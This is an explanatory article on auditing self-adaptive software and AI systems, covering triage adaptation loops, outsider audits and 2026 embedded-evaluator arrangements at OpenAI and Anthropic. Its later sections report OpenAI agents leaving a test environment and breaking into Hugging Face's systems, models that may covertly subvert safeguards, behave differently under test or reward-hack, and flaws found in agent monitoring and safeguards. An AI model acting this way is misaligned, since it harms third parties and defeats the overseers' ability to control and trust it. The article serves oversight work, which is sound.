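# Third-party auditing of autonomous adaptive software

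## Self-adaptive software and the case for an outside auditor

In third-party auditing of autonomous adaptive software, people outside the organisation that builds or runs the software examine it. They gather evidence about the system, compare that evidence with stated conditions and reach a verdict. The software is self-adaptive, which means it monitors itself and its surroundings and changes its own behaviour while running, without a person approving each change. Some cloud services work this way, adding and removing servers as demand changes, and so do some robots and remote health services.

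Adaptation makes software harder to audit. Someone who examines ordinary software on Monday can expect to find the same program on Friday, unless somebody has installed a new version. A self-adaptive system may have reconfigured itself several times in between, each time for a defensible reason, and its operators may not have noticed.

### The adaptation loop

The idea of self-adaptive software dates from the early 2000s. Weyns recounts in *Software Engineering of Self-Adaptive Systems* that IBM warned in 2003 of a "looming software complexity crisis", saying that administrators could no longer install, configure and tune large networks of computers by hand. The researchers Kephart and Chess proposed that the systems should manage themselves and people should set only the high-level objectives. Their model was the autonomic nervous system, which regulates heartbeat and body temperature without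 conscious attention.

Engineers have never settled on one definition of self-adaptive software. *An Introduction to Self-Adaptive Systems* (Weyns, 2021) uses two principles, one describing the system from the outside and the other from the inside. Seen from the outside, a self-adaptive system handles changes in its environment, in itself and in its goals with little or no human intervention. Inside, it consists of a managed system, which does the work users want done, and a separate managing system, which monitors the managed system and alters it to meet a set of goals. Weyns gives the example of a remote health service that analyses patients' vital signs and calls on outside providers to deliver drugs or answer alarms. The managing system tracks each provider's failure rate and cost, then switches providers to keep failures under a threshold as cheaply as possible.

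The managing part runs an adaptation loop called MAPE-K. Monitor collects data about the managed system and its environment. Analyse compares the data with the goals and determines whether anything needs to change. Plan puts together the actions, and Execute carries them out. All four share a store of Knowledge, which holds the goals and an up-to-date model of the system.

DAISY, a robot-assisted system for sorting patients by urgency in an accident and emergency department, illustrates the cycle. *Human empowerment in self-adaptive socio-technical systems* (Boltz, Getir Yaman and colleagues, 2024) uses it as an example. According to the University of York's project page, *DAISY*, patients use devices in a triage bay to measure their blood pressure, temperature, respiratory rate, pulse and blood oxygen, and answer questions about their age, sex and symptoms. An algorithm built from rules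 that clinicians specified then suggests possible diagnoses, investigations and simple treatments, and a clinician confirms, adds to or removes from the list. The system is not for patients who need immediate life-saving care, according to the Normative Requirements Repository's *DAISY (The Diagnostic AI System for Robot-Assisted ED Triage)*.

A healthcare expert edits DAISY's rules, and neither of these two descriptions has DAISY changing itself. Boltz and colleagues still treat it as self-adaptive. The following adaptation, including all its numbers, is an invented addition to their set-up.

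Suppose the hospital gives the triage system the goal of keeping the average session in the bay under 15 minutes. On a cold evening, patients come in with cold hands, and the blood-oxygen finger sensor often needs three attempts to get a reading.

1. Monitor logs the failed readings and the length of each session. The average over the last twenty patients has risen from 12 minutes to 19.
2. Analyse compares 19 with the limit of 15 and flags a violation.
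3. Plan runs through the permitted options. There is no second bay to open and no nurse free to take over. The remaining option is to allow one attempt at the oxygen reading and, if it fails, to rank the patient on the other four vital signs.
4. Execute changes the setting, and the average falls to 13 minutes.

The adaptation met its goal. But a patient with dangerously low oxygen, whose single reading failed, may now rank lower than the same patient would have ranked that morning, and no clinician chose this. Weyns describes a safeguard for such loops in which the system can enter a fail-safe mode or ask an operator to decide when no configuration meets the goals in the time available. This safeguard would not have helped here, because a configuration did meet the goal.

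### Four sources of change

The software's own adaptation is only one reason patients can be triaged differently in November than in June. In simple designs, engineers list the possible adaptations beforehand, so an auditor can ask for the list. More ambitious designs generate new plans from high-level goals while the system runs, so no complete list exists.

Learning from new data works differently because it changes the models behind the choices. Weyns describes a second loop above the first that identifies providers that fail at particular times of day and steers the lower loop away from them. A triage system might re-estimate every month which symptoms predict a hospital admission. Its settings would look the same, but the same patient could get a different priority.

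Developers also change the system. In Weyns's health service, staff can alter the permitted failure rate by editing a single value, but adding a goal, such as a limit on response time, also means reworking part of the managing system. In DAISY, an expert makes the equivalent change by adding or editing a rule.

Finally, users and surroundings may change while the software stays the same. For example, a neighbouring clinic may close, or patients may learn which answers move them up the queue. Boltz and colleagues add changes in the law and in people's moral preferences, which may make behaviour that was acceptable last year unacceptable.

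One of these sources of change can lead to another. In the invented case, a change in the surroundings (cold hands) set off the loop. If a learning component later trains on that evening's records, with their missing oxygen values, the effect will outlast the cold weather. Drift is the usual word for changes over time that can make an earlier finding false, whether they occur in the system's behaviour or in the people and data it encounters. An auditor who detects drift still has to find its source, because the remedy depends on it. A faulty update has an identifiable developer, but for a harmful adaptation the people to question are those who set the goals and permitted the options.

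### Audit, testing, monitoring and certification

Clinicians told the York researchers that they wanted reassurance before they would rely on DAISY. One needed to know that it "has been properly tested and does not miss anything". This is a natural request, but it is for testing rather than an audit.

An auditor compares evidence with stated conditions, called audit criteria, and reports whether the auditee (the organisation whose system or practices are being examined) meets them. One criterion might be "The system ranks no patient without an oxygen reading unless a nurse has seen that patient." A third-party auditor comes from outside the organisation that builds or runs the system. The term covers auditors whom the auditee hired or invited, auditors whom a public authority appointed, and auditors who came uninvited. A careful report also includes an assurance level, a statement of how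 much confidence the audit supports, given its access, duration and methods.

DAISY's hospital trial includes most of the activities that people confuse with auditing. ISRCTN's registry entry, *The safety and performance of an automated robotic system (DAISY)* (2024), describes a plan for 100 patients at Scarborough Hospital in northern England. The study finished on 31 March 2026 with 156 patients, according to the US National Library of Medicine's record *DAISY* (2026).

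Testing means running a system on chosen or real cases and comparing its output with the expected output. In the trial plan, researchers compare DAISY's report with the clinician's documented opinion. Monitoring is the continuing collection of data from a system in use. In the trial, staff record every safety event they observe and review the records twice a week. Certification is a formal statement by a certifying body that a product or organisation meets a standard. The closest thing to it in the trial is the CE mark on the measuring devices, which is the manufacturer's declaration that a product meets European requirements. For higher-risk devices, that declaration rests on an outside body's certificate. A research ethics committee approved the study in July 2024, months before the first patient took part.

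An auditor could use all of this as evidence, and a certificate can itself rest on an audit, but none of it amounts to a third-party audit of DAISY. *Scarborough Hospital introduces DAISY, the robot-assisted triage system* (York and Scarborough Teaching Hospitals NHS Foundation Trust, 2025) states that the hospital trust developed the system with the university and that the two led the pilot together. That seems reasonable for a pilot, since patients went back to their original place in the queue and the trust promised to treat them on the clinician's diagnosis alone. The case for an outside auditor becomes much stronger once the system's output helps to determine who waits.

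What an auditor can conclude depends heavily on access:

- With black-box access the auditor sees only inputs and outputs, for instance by sending simulated patients through the bay and noting the priority each one receives.
- Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the list of rules or a log of adaptations.
- White-box access opens the full internals, including the code and the weights (the learned numerical values) of any trained model.

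On the cold evening, a black-box auditor could discover that two identical patients received different priorities at nine in the morning and nine at night, but not whether the loop, a retrained model or a new release was responsible. The auditor could probably find the cause in an adaptation log. The source code alone might not be enough, since it was the same at both times and only the setting in the Knowledge store had changed. To cover the full internals of a self-adaptive system, white-box access therefore has to include the contents and history of that store.

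### Hard and soft ethics

An auditor also needs criteria, and for a triage system these cannot all be technical. Boltz and colleagues borrow the philosopher Luciano Floridi's distinction between hard and soft ethics. Hard ethics are values fixed in law and established social norms; their example is the GDPR, the European data protection regulation. Soft ethics are the moral preferences of individuals and groups beyond those values. In the triage room, informed consent to data collection belongs to hard ethics. Soft ethics include a patient's wish to let someone else go first and a clinician's views on overtime or on how managers use productivity figures.

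*The Runtime Dimension of Ethics in Self-Adaptive Systems* (Autili, Memon and colleagues, 2026) describes hard ethics as an envelope of law, regulation and safety requirements that limits what a system may do. Soft ethics concern the choices within those limits, where several behaviours may be defensible. Its definition of hard ethics is slightly narrower than the one Boltz and colleagues use, since it leaves out established social norms. A custom that every nurse in the department follows but no rule mentions would therefore be hard ethics under Boltz and colleagues' definition and soft ethics under this one. An auditor would have to decide how to classify it before taking on the separate, large problem of turning values into testable criteria.

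### The architecture of Boltz and colleagues

Boltz and colleagues write about self-adaptive socio-technical systems, which consist of people, organisations, software and hardware, considered together because the outcome depends on all of them. They worry that such systems will pursue goals at odds with human values, reproduce biases in their data, and ignore soft ethics altogether. In their view, regulation is necessary but slow, and responds to harms that have already happened. They propose placing two layers of software between people and the adaptive system, and an auditor outside the whole arrangement.

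The Human in this scheme may be one person, a community or society at large. The Human deals only with a Connector, which is software that the Human controls entirely. The Connector holds the Human's moral preferences, negotiates on the Human's behalf, passes back decisions with explanations and lets the Human intervene. It deals with a Mediator, which checks hard ethics and looks for a trade-off between the Human's preferences, the law and what the adaptive system needs to provide the service. Several Mediators can work side by side, each specialised in different hard ethics. The negotiation is an automated exchange between programs, under protocols that nobody has written yet.

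The Connector and the Mediator maintain Human Models, which are stored descriptions of people, including their soft ethics. The adaptive system keeps no such models, so it has to query the Mediator. For DAISY, this would reduce the need for profiling, since patients would state their preferences rather than leave the system to infer them.

A change to one element can require changes to others along the same chain. When the adaptive system changes, the Mediator has to adjust. If it then needs information that the Connector never collected, the Connector requests it from the Human. A new law affects the Mediator first and then the other elements. Every element must therefore be able to adapt, including the one that checks compliance with the law.

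The Third Party Auditor takes no part in these exchanges. It checks that the elements adhere to the given ethics and operate as defined, and it evaluates the outcomes of the whole system and how it evolves. The Mediator gets the most attention because it has to secure compliance with hard ethics even where the adaptive system does not fully comply by itself. Another reason is that the Mediator serves every user, so a fault in it can let unlawful behaviour through to all of them, whereas a faulty Connector misrepresents only the Human it serves.

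Boltz and colleagues want the adaptive system audited too, and compare this to the data protection impact assessments that organisations do under the GDPR. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the GDPR makes the organisation that handles the data responsible for the assessment, so it is a self-assessment unless someone outside reviews it.

The paper says the auditor should be a neutral institution, such as a body authorised by the state. It gives little argument for this requirement, but the design it proposes provides a reason. The Connector belongs to the Human, the adaptive system serves the needs of whoever runs it, and the Mediator negotiates an agreement between the two. An auditor attached to either side would have a stake in the agreement it was judging. The paper also leaves open who should own and operate the Mediator. If the hospital's software supplier did, it would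 be checking its own product's compliance with the law, and the auditor would be the only independent check left.

### The ethics committee in the triage example

Applied to DAISY, the scheme puts a Patient Connector in the robot and gives clinicians their own Connector. A Triage Mediator communicates with both and with the back-end that sets priorities. A neutral Ethics Committee acts as the Third Party Auditor to ensure that all elements behave correctly in triage decisions.

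In the trade-off that Boltz and colleagues describe, a patient offers to drop down the queue in favour of elderly patients whose priority is similar or lower. The Mediator may consult other patients' models to work out the exchange. The committee would have to examine even this generous offer. Somebody in pain may misjudge how ill they are, so the committee would want to know whether the Mediator checked that the longer wait was safe. It would also have to ask whether favouring elderly patients is lawful towards a younger patient further down the queue. Boltz and colleagues concede that letting people influence a system also gives them opportunities to abuse it.

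The invented cold evening is a harder case. Under the proposed architecture, the back-end change should have prompted the Mediator to check whether ranking patients on four vital signs met the hospital's safety rules, and then to either reject the change or call for a nurse. Boltz and colleagues insist on a fallback policy that can reduce the adaptive system's involvement or block it. To judge the episode afterwards, the committee would need the time of the change, the rule the Mediator applied and a list of the patients ranked in the meantime.

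Another possibility is that the Mediator began to treat a missing oxygen value as normal when it adapted to the new data format. Every log entry would then show a successful check, while some very ill patients waited too long. The committee could easily miss this if it inspected the elements one at a time. It would have to look at what happened to patients, which is a good reason for the paper to include outcomes in the auditor's task.

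The auditor that Boltz and colleagues have in mind would do a different job from the research ethics committee that approved the DAISY trial before the first patient enrolled. The auditor would have to return to the system while it was running, and would need people who could read its logs.

The paper does not explain how this should be done. It is a vision paper that reports no experiment and no working Connector or Mediator, and its application to DAISY consists of diagrams and argument. It acknowledges much of this, listing the interfaces, the added communication load, the negotiation protocols and the representation of ethics in software among the open problems. It also asks that every element give the auditor a way to assess it, but does not specify how. It provides no audit procedure and does not state what access the committee would have or how often it would inspect the system.

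Boltz and colleagues give no more detail on neutrality. They do not discuss who appoints the committee, who pays it or who can dismiss it. Authorisation by the state does not guarantee neutrality when the state also runs the hospital, as it does in the National Health Service (NHS). In their conclusion, they extend the role to non-governmental watchdogs, again without saying what would keep these independent.

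Two years later, Autili and colleagues still list the evidence needed to audit ethical decisions made at runtime as an open research question. They suggest that the system record the preferences, constraints and circumstances behind each adaptation, but they present a research agenda rather than a concrete solution. Parts of the NHS already use AI in triage, and according to RAND Europe's *Using AI to support triage and navigation in the NHS*, little is known about how well it works or for whom.

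## Who audits, and on whose authority

Several kinds of outsider could examine the hospital's triage system. The hospital trust could hire a consulting firm or invite a non-profit research group. A regulator could send inspectors, and a journalist could collect patients' accounts and publish them without the trust's permission. They might all use similar methods, but they differ in what they can demand to see and in whether anyone has to act on their findings.

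The usual terminology obscures some of these differences. Under the convention described in *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022), a company conducts a first-party audit of its own products, a customer or other contractual partner conducts a second-party audit, and an ostensibly independent body conducts a third-party audit. This groups a consultant paid by the company with a government inspector. It also leaves out academics, journalists and campaigners who examine a system uninvited, although they too gather evidence and compare it with a stated expectation.

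### Kinds of outside auditor

| Auditor | Who starts the audit | Access | Who reads the result | What the auditor can compel |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accounting or consulting firm that the auditee hires | The auditee, sometimes because a law requires an audit | Whatever the contract grants | The auditee first, others if the contract or a law provides for it | Nothing beyond the contract, though the firm can withhold a favourable opinion |
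| Non-profit or research group that the auditee invites | The auditee, sometimes after a proposal from the group | Negotiated, from test access to something like an employee's | The auditee, and the public after redactions or approval | Nothing, though the group can decline the work or publicise its limits if the terms allow |
| Government AI institute | The institute and the company, by voluntary agreement | Often early versions of a product | The company and the government, sometimes the public | Nothing under a voluntary agreement |
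| State-appointed inspectors | A regulator, on a schedule, after a complaint or because of a known risk | Premises, records and interviews | The regulator, often the public | Access, and corrections where the regulator can enforce them |
| Research ethics committee | Researchers who need its approval | The documents they submit | The researchers and their institution | Changes to the study, as a condition of approval |
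| Uninvited academics, journalists and civil society groups | The auditors themselves | Public information, black-box tests, data from volunteers | Anyone | Nothing |

A hired firm's authority depends on its contract. HireVue, which sells software for assessing job applicants, commissioned an audit from the consulting firm ORCAA. According to Raji and colleagues, HireVue controlled the scope, handled public communication about the results and made people sign a nondisclosure agreement before reading them. Pymetrics, another vendor of hiring software, helped its auditors frame the questions. Firms that audit financial statements are also chosen and paid by their clients, but they are in a stronger position because US rules require the audit and an oversight board supervises the auditors.

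State inspectors do not need an invitation. In the US, for example, a regulator selects and pays the inspectors who periodically visit every nursing home, read clinical records and interview people there. The public can see the results.

Government AI institutes often work by agreement with developers. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes its arrangements with the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) as voluntary. Such arrangements can still be productive. CAISI's experts had early access to ChatGPT Agent, which operates websites on a user's behalf, and later found two previously unknown vulnerabilities in it. By combining these with another attack, they got past its protections in about half of their attempts. But the company still makes the decision about release. UK AISI rated GPT-5.5 the world's most capable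 model on individual cyber tasks, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*, and OpenAI chose to offer the general public a version with its own safeguards.

A research ethics committee has power mainly before a study starts. The committee that approved the DAISY trial could have prevented the researchers from enrolling patients by refusing approval. Once a hospital adopts a system for routine care, there may be no study left to approve, so the Ethics Committee that Boltz and colleagues imagine would need powers closer to those of an inspectorate.

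Uninvited auditors can investigate any question they choose, but their work sometimes gets them into legal trouble. Raji and colleagues list several cases. New York University researchers studying how Facebook delivers advertisements received a cease-and-desist order. Instagram threatened the German group AlgorithmWatch with legal action, and the face-recognition company Clearview AI subpoenaed civil society watchdogs.

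### The case for auditors the auditee did not choose

Raji and colleagues wrote their paper in response to policies that concentrated on audits companies commission, pay for and control themselves, including the GDPR, the proposed US Algorithmic Accountability Act and several state and city proposals. They want outsiders to have a formal role, and they begin their argument with what insiders leave out.

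Internal teams tend to ask questions that matter to the company's customers and regulators. Developers of policing software, for example, listen to the police who use it, while residents of the areas under surveillance may have other concerns. Internal teams may also prefer to examine what they can measure easily. Critics accused Twitter, Facebook and HireVue of focusing on narrow fairness problems and diverting attention from privacy, misinformation and whether the product worked.

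Insiders who ask a difficult question may be unable to publish the answer. Raji and colleagues cite reports that Facebook suppressed its own researchers' warnings about bias and misinformation. They also note that Google dismissed researchers from an internal AI team and blocked them from publishing criticism of large language models. An outside consultant can face the same problem if the client controls publication.

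Raji and colleagues compare thirteen American audit schemes from older fields, ranging from organic food to clinical trials. The auditee chooses and pays the auditor in six of the ten third-party schemes, and a regulator does so in the other four. All ten give auditors some access to otherwise confidential information, and the six in which the auditee chooses also require the auditor to be accredited by a recognised body. Auditors of AI could rely on neither such access nor such accreditation.

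Raji and colleagues conclude that the label "third party" can mean very little. If a company selects and pays its auditor, decides the scope and access, and has few obligations afterwards, the audit may be "functionally indistinguishable" from one the company does itself. This seems right, and these conditions are useful to check in any particular arrangement. But the argument is about incentives and institutions, and most of its evidence comes from fields other than AI.

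The main difficulty is that outsiders usually know less about a system than insiders do. An auditor who stays with one client learns how its systems work, so Raji and colleagues acknowledge that the case for rotating auditors is mixed. They would rather have a regulator, an accreditation body or a central fund choose or pay auditors in place of the client, with guaranteed access. That would help professional auditors more than it would help journalists.

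The paper's "outsiders" thus include public agencies, which may get access but not look for the right thing, and academics and campaigners, who often have the right question but no access. For example, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had tested face recognition software regularly for years without measuring how its errors differed between demographic groups. Uninvited researchers drew attention to these differences.

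### The follow-up to Gender Shades

In 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published *Gender Shades*, a black-box audit of commercial software that classifies a person's gender from a photograph. They tested products from Microsoft and IBM, along with Face++ from the Chinese company Megvii, on 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The highest error rate for any product was 34.7% for darker-skinned women and 0.8% for lighter-skinned men.

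Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini then checked whether the publicity had changed anything. For *Actionable Auditing* (2019), they ran the same photographs through newer versions of the three products. Error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. They also tested Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not named. Amazon's software misclassified 31.4% of the darker-skinned women and Kairos's 22.5%.

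This is good evidence that an audit without legal force can improve a product. The three companies had no contract with the auditors and no duty to respond, but all three released better versions. The difference from Amazon and Kairos suggests that publicly naming a company made it act.

However, Amazon and Kairos were not in the first test, so nobody knows how much they had improved by the second. The named companies also knew what kind of photographs the auditors used and may have concentrated on those. A lower error rate on portraits of politicians does not guarantee a similar improvement on poor photographs of other people.

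Gender Shades, an uninvited audit, influenced not only the three companies but also what NIST, a government body, tested for. Raji and colleagues credit it with exposing the omission of demographic differences from NIST's tests. When NIST later measured them, it found that some software misidentified Asian and African American people up to 100 times as often as white men.

This case favoured uninvited auditors because anyone could send a photograph to these products and the correct answers were easy to establish. DAISY has no public interface, so a researcher would need the hospital's permission even to put a simulated patient through the triage bay. Whether a patient should have ranked third or fifth is also a matter of clinical judgement.

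### Invited evaluators before September 2026

Developers of the most capable AI models control access in much the same way. The public can test a released model, but only the developer can share an unreleased version or the records of its training. Outsiders have therefore needed the developer's invitation to evaluate these.

AI companies' early invitations gave outside evaluators little authority. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, worked with OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude and then asked people not to call this work an audit. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* explains why. METR's staff had signed nondisclosure agreements and had no right to report their findings outside the companies. Nobody formally expected the results to influence release decisions, and METR had too little access for a proper evaluation.

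Access had improved by June 2026, when METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI provided the final model, a "railfree" version and the raw chain of thought, which is the text a model produces while working towards an answer. It also answered questions about its practices. But its communications and legal team still had to approve METR's public post.

Apollo Research, an evaluation company, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that better access to the finished model is not enough. A model can do harm inside the developer's company long before its release. Much of the risk depends on the developer's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. A model may also recognise a test and behave differently during it.

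Apollo's main example is an incident from July 2026. A group of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) left their test environment during a cybersecurity exercise and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Apollo says the problem arose much earlier in development than outsiders usually test, so a test of the final model could not have caught it. The argument is even stronger for self-adaptive software, which may have no final version to test.

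### The pledges by Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, Anthropic committed to embedding outside evaluators in the company with access similar to its staff's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised "employee-like access." Both companies signed the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that includes outside evaluation.

OpenAI has published four areas for safety assessors to test and seven principles for them to follow, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. One principle gives the company time to fix problems before publication, which is reasonable when a finding would help an attacker. But a company that proposes what its assessors should test also strongly influences what goes unexamined.

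Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR a month after the pledge, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The company says it has started to give a METR team employee-like access and that METR will publish its risk assessments. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports the terms. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question in public without revealing what they conceal.

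Few other evaluators have such terms. Anthropic is developing three tiers of evaluators. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in this tier and reviews the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. Only METR is in the highest tier. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, although Accenture has other business with Anthropic.

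One of METR's investigations at Anthropic has already led to a public report, on how much AI is speeding up the company's research. As the blogger thezvi recounts in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI's own contribution. A company might prefer to announce such a finding itself, if at all, so its publication counts in favour of the arrangement. But METR also said that Anthropic had redacted some of the findings that most informed METR's conclusions about risk, so readers cannot check whether those findings support the conclusions.

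OpenAI had tried embedding outside researchers earlier, from 21 July to 11 August. METR and the non-profit Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents, and they found several vulnerabilities. Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes much stricter terms than METR later obtained at Anthropic. OpenAI staff accompanied the researchers, and the researchers' computers never left the premises. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public received a broad summary. The researchers could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. OpenAI said it had fixed the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this.

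### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Much of their work concerns alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developers intend. In the table, a checkpoint is a saved version of a model from some point in its training.

| Evaluator | What it examines | Access | What it will publish |
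| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect this | Six people for four months, with selected models, checkpoints, training data, monitoring systems and approved staff | Two reports, subject to redactions |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run (training by trial and reward) | Samples of the run's checkpoints, records of the model's behaviour and monitoring records | A report, under OpenAI's protocol for publication and disclosure periods |
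| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests after training | Six weeks on site, with selected models, tests, results, safety documents and researchers | Its assessment of the tests, without results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training, to find and correct unwanted behaviour | Its researchers work at OpenAI with Goodfire's own analysis platform | Some lessons, though the findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

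Apollo's assignment comes closest to an audit with explicit criteria. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reproduces four claims that Apollo will assess:

1. Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their safeguards.
2. Demanding tests do not provoke such behaviour.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. The reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable.

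Each claim could turn out to be false, and Apollo will report its methods, its conclusions and the questions it could not assess.

METR has more freedom but a narrower subject. It sets its own priorities for studying one training run, which OpenAI acknowledges is less than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed. A second METR assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, still needs an agreed scope.

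Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce will mainly examine OpenAI's tests rather than search for dangerous behaviour itself. It will investigate how well the tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task as intended. An assessment of about eight weeks may follow in early 2027, with information on how test results affect decisions about release.

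Goodfire's work is harder to call an audit. Goodfire will help OpenAI debug models, and the published description gives no criteria for reaching a verdict. thezvi thinks it looks a lot like contract work. The work may well make the models safer, but it gives the public little basis for judging OpenAI.

The limits on access have attracted the most criticism. Apollo may speak only to staff OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects to this restriction because employees help evaluators find their blind spots. Von Arx also objects that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replies that assessors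 can ask to speak to more employees and that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet.

Evidence from an older field supports Von Arx's concern. Raji and colleagues cite a study of monitoring by the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers, which missed several major violations. The study's author blamed this partly on managers who screened the information and interviews beforehand. Anthropic, by contrast, encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, which summarises a TechCrunch report.

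OpenAI may withhold material from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) reports that the company has agreed not to withhold material merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

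Apollo differs from an internal team in having these rights to explain what is missing. In other respects, the agreements resemble the weak third-party audits that Raji and colleagues describe. OpenAI chose all four organisations, had to agree to the scope and access, and will decide what to do about the results. In many cases it also approves the individual assessors, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

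thezvi calls the four evaluators good choices and welcomes the work, but does not think that it fulfils Altman's pledge. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI recently dismissed agree that the company has retreated. thezvi's most important point concerns the subject matter, since none of the assessments checks directly whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Transluce's possible second assessment would come closest. An auditor could find no misbehaviour in a model and still be unable to tell the public whether the company would have stopped if there had been some.

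### Capacity and expertise

More access also gives auditors more to read. METR's staff and a colleague from another non-profit had six days on site, over three visits, to investigate the Hugging Face incident. Mother Jones reports that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, though they considered the agents less reliable than human researchers. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He gives no calculation to support this. Six people can investigate one part of a company, but they would find it much harder to give assurance about the whole.

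Evaluators who come in just before a release have even less time. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that SecureBio agreed to assess OpenAI's Astra model in five business days and reduced the scope to fit, but then got only four. A voluntary standard for evaluators says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the non-profit AI Futures Project, attributes such terms to the companies' bargaining power. An evaluator who refuses them may lose access.

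Large accounting and consulting firms can supply more people, but their usual staff may know how to trace a payment or inspect a factory without knowing how to test a learning system. The firms therefore depend on specialists such as Faculty. Auditors of a triage system would also need clinicians.

Raji and colleagues note that US regulators lacked the capacity to audit algorithms, and that a 2022 bill proposed 75 new positions at the Federal Trade Commission. The Food and Drug Administration, which reviews medical devices before they reach the market, largely relied on companies' own tests of AI devices, and those tests used limited data from the past.

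Research ethics committees are used to weighing risks to patients, and their members often include clinicians and lay people. They usually lack engineers who could follow a system's changes from week to week. In the UK the members are volunteers, so it is unrealistic to expect them to supervise a system continuously.

Expertise is also limited by the state of the research. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that researchers have not worked out how to evaluate even the simplest AI effectively, and that results become less reliable as evaluation moves from a model to a system and then to several interacting agents. By that reasoning, self-adaptive socio-technical systems are among the harder ones to evaluate, and hiring better auditors would not solve the problem.

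Academics can match professional auditors in skill, as Gender Shades showed, but they choose a few systems to audit and may never check them again. Journalists and civil society groups often have to discover first that an organisation uses an algorithm at all. The people an algorithm harms may lack the technical vocabulary to describe what happened. In the invented example of the cold evening, a patient who waited too long would know how long they waited and perhaps that the finger sensor had failed. A journalist with a hundred such accounts might show a pattern, but could not identify the setting that caused it.

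## Turning human values into criteria an auditor can test

An auditor cannot test a value such as autonomy directly. Two competent people could read the same log of the hospital's triage system and disagree about whether the system had respected patients' autonomy. They need a criterion narrow enough that they can check it against the log, but every step that narrows it leaves out part of the original value.

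### From a value to a rule

*From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules* (Townsend, Paterson and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to take these steps. It is written for engineers who design robots, but auditors can use the same method to develop criteria. It covers social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural (SLEEC) norms, and its example is a robot that helps people get dressed at home.

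Townsend and colleagues start by listing principles that matter where the robot will operate. They take these from law, professional codes and moral philosophy, and from users, carers and other people with a stake in the robot. Autonomy, for example, is too abstract to act on, so they look for more concrete proxies for it, including consent and giving the robot instructions. They then match each proxy with something the robot can do, such as recognising speech, because a rule about something the robot can neither perceive nor do would be useless.

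This produces a preliminary rule that the robot opens the curtains when the user asks. The stakeholders then ask what could go wrong. The user may be undressed, in which case following the rule would respect their autonomy but compromise their privacy. The stakeholders keep the rule but add an exception, known as a defeater, for when the user is undressed. An exception can raise new concerns, so the group repeats the process until nobody has any more. Townsend and colleagues acknowledge that the finished rules do not cover everything in the principle. A set of privacy rules, for example, covers only certain features of privacy in one setting.

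In 2023 Getir Yaman and colleagues published a small formal language for such rules, which Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues (2025) describe in *LEGOS-SLEEC*. A rule has the form "when X, do Y within time T, unless Z", where X is an event, Y is an action the system must take or avoid, and Z is a condition the system can check.

*Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models* (Feng, Marsso and colleagues, 2024) includes sample rules for DAISY written in the language. One is "when MeetingUser then ExaminingPatient within 30 minutes unless patientStressed". Another keeps DAISY from examining patients of a particular religion unless the patient directs otherwise or there is a medical emergency.

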